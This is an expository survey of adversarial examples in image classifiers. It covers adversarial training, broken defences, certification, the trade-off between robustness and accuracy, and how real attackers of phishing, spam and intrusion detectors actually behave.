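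Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Some repeated a feature many times, and removing the extra copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of objects. Their main explanation was that the network only learns to separate classes. It divides the space of possible images among its labels, so the region assigned to "baseball" can be far larger than the part that contains baseballs. An image far from every boundary can then receive high confidence even if it looks nothing like the training images.

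Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolution was unnecessary for simpler datasets. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, and it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98% of cases. Most possible inputs are noise of this kind, so such errors are common among possible inputs even if adversarial examples are improbable in natural data.

The network in this test had to divide its probability among ten digits and had no option for "none of these", although it could have divided the probability evenly. Goodfellow and colleagues then replaced the final stage with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten. It still classified 68% of the noise images as digits.

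Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a class for fooling images and retraining. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this made no difference, and evolutionary search still found meaningless images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence on fooling images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formula as the fooling images, into the new class. It had learned to detect the style of the pictures, which is less useful than detecting whether they show anything.

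### The "Potemkin village" argument

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from adversarial examples. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts that looks like a real village only from the expected viewpoint. The argument can be put like this:

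1. A classifier can have high test accuracy without having the concept, such as "panda".
2. Someone who had the concept would not change the verdict after this small alteration.
3. The classifier does change its verdict.
4. So the classifier lacks the concept.

A classifier can almost certainly reach high accuracy without learning the concept. The blood test that detected students would have had excellent test results, and classifier B above makes no errors on its data. Still, an accurate classifier has usually learned something relevant, so high accuracy is evidence in its favour.

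In tests on ordinary deep networks, the classifier gave nearly every image a different label after a small change. Combining networks did not help much. An average of twelve networks still mislabelled 91% of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered to fool all twelve.

The small changes that fool classifiers also influence people slightly, but they rarely change how people label an image. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat, even though the photograph showed something else. With changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the version altered towards the class in the question 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network that the researchers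 had not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people had to label a single altered image, they made few errors even with changes of up to 16 levels.

Meaningless images are a different test because they have no correct label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which of two labels a machine had given to such an image, and 74% of the guesses were right. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found much weaker agreement when the alternatives were harder. For example, AlexNet confidently gave the label "volcano" to an image containing a bright orange curve, and people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, people chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.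 They could often see which feature had influenced the network, but that feature did not point to a single object.

Even if people give an image the same label after it is altered, they may not be doing so because they have the concept. Their eyes may not be precise enough to notice a change of 2 brightness levels. People also make mistakes about things they understand well. Someone who bites into a wax apple still has the concept of an apple. So a mistake alone does not show that a concept is missing, and the argument has to rely on the kind of mistake. A wax apple looks like an apple, whereas the altered panda does not look like a gibbon. Almost every image also has a slightly altered version that the network gets wrong in this way, often with more than 90% confidence.

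Low confidence on unusual inputs would not show that a classifier had learned the concept, though. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network that mislabelled 55% of altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 61% on ordinary digits. Even so, RBF units generalise poorly because they respond only to inputs close to what they have learned.

Adversarial examples show that a classifier's rule for "panda" differs from the human one, even for images almost identical to ordinary photographs of pandas. Saying that the classifier "lacks the concept" is too strong if that means it has learned nothing about pandas. The examples alone do not show whether its rule relies on accidents of training or, as some researchers later argued, on real patterns that people cannot see.

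### Where the training data ran out

One reply to the Potemkin village argument is that failure on improbable inputs shows only which inputs the training data didn't cover. Natural images occupy a thin part of the space of possible images. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that a classifier can label every image in that part correctly and still fail just outside it, and that there are more ways to fool the classifier when more directions lead out of that part.

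*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) explains how small changes can fool a classifier in a simplified case. If the training data never vary in some direction, training leaves the first layer's weights in that direction at their initial values. Those weights don't affect the network's scores on the data, but they do affect its score on an image that an attacker moves in that direction. Real data fit this case only approximately. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variation.

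*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tested whether training on more unmodified images would eliminate adversarial examples. It used artificial images, so the researchers knew exactly which inputs the generating process could produce. After training on 66 million of them, the classifier made most of its ordinary errors on genuinely difficult cases, but adversarial examples were still common. Attacks became over 90% less effective when the researchers added small disturbances to the training images, or allowed the attacker to use only images that the process could have produced. The remaining failures were mostly on images that people also found harder to label.

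This supports the reply, at least for artificial images, but it also shows why collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. The extra images lie in the same thin region, while the attacker's images lie outside it. Missing data also may not explain every failure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that other researchers have found adversarial examples within the region of natural images.

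The reply also does not explain a difference between people and classifiers. People still recognise a panda when calculated noise is added to the image, even though they have not practised on such images. A network could in principle learn to do the same. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a large enough network with at least one hidden layer can represent a function that stays constant near each training image, which a linear classifier cannot do. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function, though adversarial training is meant to teach it one. Adversarial examples are therefore better evidence about what a network has learned from ordinary training than about what it can learn.

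## Attempts to remove the failures, 2014 to 2026

A good test score does not rule out adversarial examples, but this would matter much less if developers could easily remove them. The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014 with their fast gradient sign method. It worked well against that method, but attackers have others, and most of the work since then has gone into finding defences that withstand them.

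### Training on the attacker's examples

The 2014 version minimised an equal mixture of two losses, one on the original image and one on the same image after the attack:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed the altered images throughout training, so the attacks always targeted the network's current weights. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of up to the same size left that error between 86% and 90%. This adversarial training also reduced the error on ordinary digits, from 1.14% to about 0.78% for a large network.

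The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, however, and an attacker can take many. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when the permitted change was large, networks trained on single-step examples had no resistance to multi-step attacks. They described what a robust network should achieve as a minimax problem:

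min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ(x) of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average. If the worst loss on an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

Neither part has an exact solution for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues alternated between approximate ones. For CIFAR-10 they let each pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Each round of training went as follows:

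1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the permitted range.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, return it to the edge of the range.
4. Repeat the move and the correction until the search has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

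The search could miss a much worse change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the network's loss on them was nearly the same. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other attacks that follow the gradient would not do much better.

With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.2% of natural images correctly. With adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy under a single-step attack was 56.1%, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have overestimated its robustness. MNIST was easier, with 98.8% accuracy on natural digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack. Some networks were too small for adversarial training. They could learn to classify ordinary images, but gave every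 image the same label when trained against the multi-step attack.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A single adversarial example refutes a claim that a classifier is robust on that input, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the attack may have been poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often this had misled researchers. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of them completely and one partly.

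All seven defenses made it hard for an attacker to calculate a useful gradient. Adversarial examples still existed near the classifiers' inputs, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Biggio and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with PDF detectors.

One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The defence's developers devised an attack for such inputs, which left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50%. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to calculate the network's answer but a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial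 training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers attacked it using only a small set of fixed sizes and paddings, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and they considered an attack on the full range computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples from that range, which reduced accuracy to zero.

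Some of the original results contained warning signs. Adversarial examples made for a different model had reduced the accuracy of the combined thermometer defence to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can also use examples made for another model, so the white-box attack should have done at least as well. Another sign of a faulty attack is that the model still classifies some images correctly when the attacker may change them without limit, since the attacker could then turn any image into a picture of something else.

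The two defences that Athalye and colleagues did not circumvent both used adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy in the new tests.

Researchers now often compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Using the same attacks makes the results comparable, but developers may design defences that withstand only those attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks. These attacks later proved just as necessary for testing defences of language models.

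### Proving that no failure exists

Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change within a stated distance alters the label. The simplest proofs limit how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose that the score for any class changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the top class leads every other class by m. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the leading score can fall by at most Lr and a rival's can rise by at most Lr. The label therefore cannot change as long as

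2Lr < m, or r < m / (2L)

For example, with a lead of 4 and L = 10, every change smaller than 0.2 is harmless. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a result of this form that requires the limit on L to hold only near the image.

It is hard to prove a value of L that is low enough to be useful. With the limit of about 800,000 that follows from Szegedy and colleagues' figures for AlexNet, a lead of 4 certifies a distance of only 0.0000025. The true rate of change near a given photograph may be far lower, but measuring it by search has the same problem as testing with attacks, because the search may miss the steepest direction. Yang and colleagues ran such a search on CIFAR-10, and the steepest rates they found averaged 426 for an ordinary network and 26 for an adversarially trained one. The difference helps to explain why adversarial training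 works, but rates found by search cannot certify a distance.

Developers can build a network whose scores provably change slowly everywhere, but Yang and colleagues note that the methods available in 2020 produced networks that could not represent very complicated functions. Other researchers certify a randomised classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. The classifier estimates the majority from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

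A certificate applies only to the kind of change it specifies, up to a stated distance. A certificate for small changes to each pixel value does not cover a slight rotation of the image, which can change many pixel values a lot. A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified. Real attackers may not keep to such small changes.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

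The network that Mądry and colleagues made robust was about 8 percentage points less accurate on natural images than the ordinary one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the loss grew with the size of the change that the network had to resist:

| Largest permitted change, CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
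|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% (ordinary training) | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Including unaltered images in adversarial training recovered some of the lost natural accuracy, but usually reduced robustness by a similar amount. With few training images, adversarial training could instead improve natural accuracy, as it did on MNIST in particular.

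Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss may be unavoidable, and constructed a task in which it provably is. The label y is either 1 or −1. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d further features equals ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these features is almost useless alone, but their average is 0.03y plus noise with standard deviation only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

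An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that average from around 0.03y to around −0.03y, which makes its sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift is far too small to reverse the first feature, so a classifier that uses only it is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. To do better on natural data, a classifier has to rely on the features that the attacker can reverse, which Tsipras and colleagues call non-robust features.

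They prove that if the first feature is right with probability p, any classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on natural data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, because the task itself puts accuracy on natural data in conflict with accuracy under attack.

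Yang and colleagues replied that classes of real images do not overlap as they do in the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual permitted change of 0.031. If classes are always this far apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by giving each image the label of the class that contains the nearest image. A slightly altered image of a cat is still closer to the original than to any image of a dog.

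But building that classifier requires every image that belongs to each class, and a developer has only a sample. A new picture of a cat may well be closer to a picture of a dog in the sample than to any picture of a cat in it. Yang and colleagues show that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but acknowledge that training one is a further problem.

They blamed current training methods, because adversarially trained networks did much worse on new images than on their training images. One network was 99.8% accurate on CIFAR-10's natural training images and 83.5% on its test images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This raised one robust network's accuracy on natural images from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network was still more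 accurate on natural images, at 96.7%.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that robust classifiers can exist even when no learning method reliably finds them. It constructs a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. The sign of the same feature gives the label in every task, so one learning method always finds a classifier with 100% natural accuracy. But an attacker can reverse that sign, and the robust rule differs from task to task. Averaged over the family, every learning method has robust accuracy below 51%.

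Accuracy and robustness seem compatible for real images, since people recognise objects well and small changes rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a machine that stopped using those patterns would lose its advantage. It is still unknown how much accuracy a robust classifier must lose on photographs, but every widely used method for making classifiers robust has reduced accuracy somewhat at the standard perturbation sizes.

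### Image classifiers in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset when each pixel value may change by a fixed amount. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Collection | Largest permitted change | Robust accuracy | Natural accuracy of the same model | Best natural accuracy of an ordinary model |
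|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017. These three models date from 2024, and RobustBench has no newer ones. Their natural accuracy is lower than that of the best ordinary models partly because those models use other kinds of network. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models' natural accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

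Much of the progress has come from more computation and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that the usual ten-step search makes each training step take nine times as much computation. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but their best model, trained on 500 million images, about seven-eighths of them artificial, reached 73.7% robust accuracy. They predicted from the trend across many smaller models that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. This forecast assumes the training methods of 2024, and better ones could change it.

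Some of the remaining errors may come from the test itself. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best model, and on average they were right on about 64%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the object in their label, and some of these had become recognisable pictures of something else. Leaving out the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5%. The study was small and the raters were not independent, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8 levels never alters the correct label. If that assumption is wrong, a certificate for that distance would guarantee the original label even for images it no longer fits.

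Bartoldson and colleagues also gave these images to GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, and it labelled 44% correctly. The attack had targeted a different network, so this tested how well it transferred to GPT-4. An attack designed for GPT-4 could have lowered its accuracy further.

Training on a very large and varied collection of images has not removed the failures either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* tests CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Real images typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". The researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient to produce images that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a cat". They could do the same for a string of meaningless letters.

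## Whether real attackers need such inputs, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training and certification usually protect an image classifier against an attacker who is given a natural image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers must work under these constraints and found none. Robust classifiers generally make more mistakes on natural images, so if real attackers use other methods, developers may be giving up accuracy for no extra security.

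### What attackers are free to change

By 2018, well over fifty papers had evaluated defences by their robust accuracy under small changes to the input. Many cited security as the motivation, but few mentioned a real system and almost none discussed one at length.

Gilmer and colleagues started from products that people already attack, or plausibly might, and sorted the attackers by what they can submit:

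| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version of a given input that people cannot tell from the original | None found |
| A version of a given input with the same content, however visibly altered | A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Any input that would not make an onlooker suspicious | A banned visitor who walks past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
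| Any input that carries a certain content or does a certain job | A spammer whose message must contain an advertisement |
| Anything at all | A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate has to show this particular fight, but his viewers want to watch it and will accept a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the boxing. Pirates have even filmed a television screen. The spammer has more freedom because he can write a new message around the advertisement instead of altering a given one. Malware authors have the same freedom, since any program will do if it runs and causes the damage. The thief has no audience and is limited only by what he can build and hold up to the phone.

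Some of these attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, for instance because the attack would take longer to discover. But if an undetectable change fails, they can try a visible one or start from a different input. The usual measures of distance are also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of the pixel values a lot, but hardly anyone will see the difference.

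### Easier ways to do the same damage

A common example in the defence literature was a stop sign with small alterations that would make a self-driving car misclassify it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and against any car. A calculated alteration requires effort and expertise, and may not work on the car's actual software.

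The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down and no detector finds every standing sign. They also have to deal with pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A detector that resisted small alterations but missed ordinary signs more often could therefore make the car less safe.

Other popular examples have the same weakness. An intruder could wear patterned glasses that make a camera take him for an employee, but a good prosthetic mask would fool both the camera and a human guard. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person might review the ticket. Buying a clear spray meant to make plates unreadable in photographs would be simpler.

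These are thought experiments, and Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches that do not reflect a complete understanding of each threat. The scenarios also mostly concern a single attack. An attacker who wanted a lasting effect might take the trouble to alter a sign subtly, because the change could stay in place for months, while somebody would soon notice a fallen sign and put it back up. Still, anyone who proposes a defence against undetectable changes as a security measure should be able to name an attacker who needs to make such changes.

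### Submitting natural inputs until one fails

An attacker may not have to alter any inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits natural inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This works against any classifier whose test error is above zero, and a defence that raises test error makes it easier. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 4.8% of natural images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training, so an attacker would need on average about 21 images to find a mistake after ordinary training and about 8 after adversarial training. The attacker could then submit the same image repeatedly, as in Goodfellow's calculation.

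People fool classifiers for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They presumably knew nothing about the app's internals and had no special expertise.

The test set attack is useless to someone who needs a particular image to get through, such as a person who wants to post humiliating pictures of a former partner on a site that screens for them. That attacker can alter the picture as visibly as he likes, as long as it still shows her. Gilmer and colleagues simulated this case by attacking the MNIST handwritten digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defence against small changes to each pixel. They required only that the digit stay clearly readable.

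They first changed the background freely but left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke alone, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They then drew a single line across the digit at a random angle and position, which requires no knowledge of the network. If the network still gave the right answer, they tried again with another line. The median number of tries needed to cause an error was 6. If every line had the same independent chance of causing an error, that chance would be between 11% and 13%, roughly ten times the network's error rate on natural digits.

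Mądry and colleagues never claimed that their network would withstand such changes, but the result supports Carlini and colleagues' warning that resistance to small changes may not carry over to realistic attacks. Allowing larger changes in training would not have been a natural next step, because the altered backgrounds were so far from the originals that a permitted range wide enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

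Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing classifiers on kinds of alteration that their developers did not use in training, and looking for protection outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant can announce every command it receives, so that its owner notices one hidden in a television advertisement. A website can ban an account after its first prohibited upload, which would stop an attacker who needs even six tries with the same account. They also suggest that researchers who study small changes could present their work as a contribution to machine learning in general instead of to security, since errors found by an optimiser are still worth removing if possible.

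### When robustness is worth its cost

Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of it, and the paper includes his view in a separate subsection. His co-authors argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes on a larger share of the possible inputs. Goodfellow replied that the size of that share is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each image, so all its outputs together take up no volume among the possible images, yet nearly all of them fool an undefended network. He thinks security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, whether they transfer to other models and whether an attacker can repeat them.

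He therefore wanted developers to estimate how often an attacker would be present. Assuming that there is never an attacker is usually too optimistic, and assuming that there always is one is usually too pessimistic. This leads to a simple rule for choosing between two classifiers. Suppose a share q of all inputs are attacks. The ordinary classifier is right on a fraction N₀ of natural inputs and R₀ of attacks, and the robust one on N₁ and R₁. Their overall accuracies are

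ordinary: (1 − q)N₀ + qR₀

robust: (1 − q)N₁ + qR₁

The robust classifier does better when its gain on attacks outweighs its loss on natural inputs:

q(R₁ − R₀) > (1 − q)(N₀ − N₁)

Solving for q gives the break-even share:

q* = (N₀ − N₁) / [(N₀ − N₁) + (R₁ − R₀)]

q* is the natural accuracy lost divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy gained under attack. If a robust classifier loses 5 points on natural inputs and gains 50 under attack, q* is 5/55, or 9.1%. In the CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues, q* rises from 3.6% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels to 23% for changes of up to 8, because resisting larger changes loses more natural accuracy and gains less accuracy under attack.

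Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the choice with a plot from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logit pairing extends adversarial training by penalising a network for giving different scores to an image and its altered version. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% for an undefended network to 27.9%. According to the plot, attacks of the tested kind would have to make up at least 7.1% of inputs to justify this defence. These figures imply that the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2 points.

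The plot also includes a network with adversarial training but no pairing. It was more accurate on natural images than the paired network and more robust than the undefended one, but it was never the best choice. Its accuracy under attack was 3.9%, so whenever attacks were common enough for it to outperform the undefended network, the paired network outperformed both.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the defence with up to 1,000 steps, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the defence still lowers natural accuracy by 2 points but raises accuracy under attack by at most 0.6, the break-even share q* rises from 7.1% to about 77% or more. Engstrom and colleagues tested the models that the defence's developers had released. The developers accepted the result but said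 that their figures came from other, unreleased models. Any estimate of q* depends on the measured accuracy under attack, and a stronger attack can only raise q*.

The rule also counts every error equally. If an error on an attack does k times as much harm as an error on a natural input, the gain counts k times:

q* = (N₀ − N₁) / [(N₀ − N₁) + k(R₁ − R₀)]

With 5 points lost, 50 gained and k = 10, the break-even share falls from 9.1% to 1%. For spam, the correction can raise the share instead, because blocking an important email is worse than delivering an advertisement.

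Attackers who respond to the defence are harder to allow for. Under the rule, q is a fixed share of attacks of a known kind, but a spammer who meets a filter that resists one trick will switch to another, which the filter may be no better at stopping. Developers therefore need to know what attackers do as well as how many there are.

### What attackers have been seen to do

At a research seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Some attendees then looked for evidence with colleagues from security companies and Meta, and published the results in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The title refers to the gradient calculations behind most research attacks.

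Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from a gradient calculation or from "adversarial examples" as researchers usually understand the term. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the phishers had used simple tricks that have been known for decades.

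This is good evidence that old tricks still work on modern classifiers, but the sample could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks because it consisted of pages near the detector's decision boundary. An attacker who computed gradients could have pushed a page well past that boundary, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, and the detector would have accepted it without sending it to an expert.

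A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block bulk attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach, so an attack that reliably fools the neural network is of little use to a spammer whom an earlier layer has already stopped. The system also delays its response and bases its verdict on several layers, so a spammer may not learn which message caused a block or even that a classifier was involved.

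The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first of the leading teams to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a criminal paying for people's time might well have preferred the third-placed team's approach.

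Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. The researchers quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks that computing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces a stream of varied attacks with no shared feature defenders could recognise.

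The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is stronger than the paper's evidence, as Apruzzese and colleagues recognise. On their poster, they write that maybe real attackers do compute gradients, but "we cannot prove it (yet)". A defender who finds a strange file usually can't tell whether its maker computed gradients, copied somebody else's trick or got lucky. A successful attack may also go unnoticed, and a company that notices one has little reason to publicise it. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on how to recognise such inputs after the fact.

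### Phishing pages with altered logos

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven published methods on a larger sample of real attacks, 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. These methods compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands. If a page looks like Facebook but has a different web address, it is probably a fake. Most of the methods did considerably worse than their developers had reported on smaller, curated collections. For example, Phishpedia, which compares logos, caught 70% of the pages, even after the researchers had updated its list of logos.

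Ji and colleagues manually examined 1,000 phishing pages missed by each of six detection methods. For the four methods that use logos, visible differences from the genuine page accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. Some phishers had removed the logo, changed its colour, set it in capitals or covered part of the page with a pop-up window. Some of the differences may not have been attempts to evade a detector. For example, old versions of a logo accounted for 19% of Phishpedia's misses, and a phisher may use an old logo because he copied the page years ago.

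The other misses had logos much like the real ones, and many scored just below the threshold for recognising the brand. One fake Facebook logo differed from the real one in places that affected the classifier more than they would affect a person. Ji and colleagues suggest that some phishers may be adjusting their pages to stay below such thresholds. This is possible, but careless copying of real logos could also explain the near misses, and phishers probably had little reason to tune their pages to these particular research models.

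The researchers also altered the logos on screenshots of 110 well-known websites and gave the pages misspelled web addresses, as a phisher would. Phishpedia caught 68% of these pages when the logo was intact. Small calculated changes to the logo, made with five methods, reduced this to between 53% and 62%. Blurring the logo reduced it to 32%, and deleting it reduced it to 11%. Deleting the logo requires no calculation, though a page without one may deceive fewer visitors.

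Some phishers avoid the classifier. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* examines 1,551 malicious messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed every security layer. Many of the tactics it investigates try to detect whether a visitor to the phishing page is a person or an automated scanner, in order to hide the harmful content from scanners. Improving a classifier's robust accuracy would not help against these tactics.

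Researchers who study network intrusions have reached similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that research attacks are especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that intruders cannot see inside a deployed detector, which is not built to answer their queries. The measurements the detector uses also depend on one another, so an intruder cannot adjust each one freely. The paper says there is still no concrete evidence of an intruder who used gradients, but it bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, not on a new search for cases.

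### How much access outsiders have

Many research attacks assume the attacker knows the classifier's internals or can send it thousands of inputs. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box attack requires. An attacker who did not need to see the model could have attacked 34.6% of the systems, including those that let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model.

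They also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries allowed or needed | Companies' systems | Published attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

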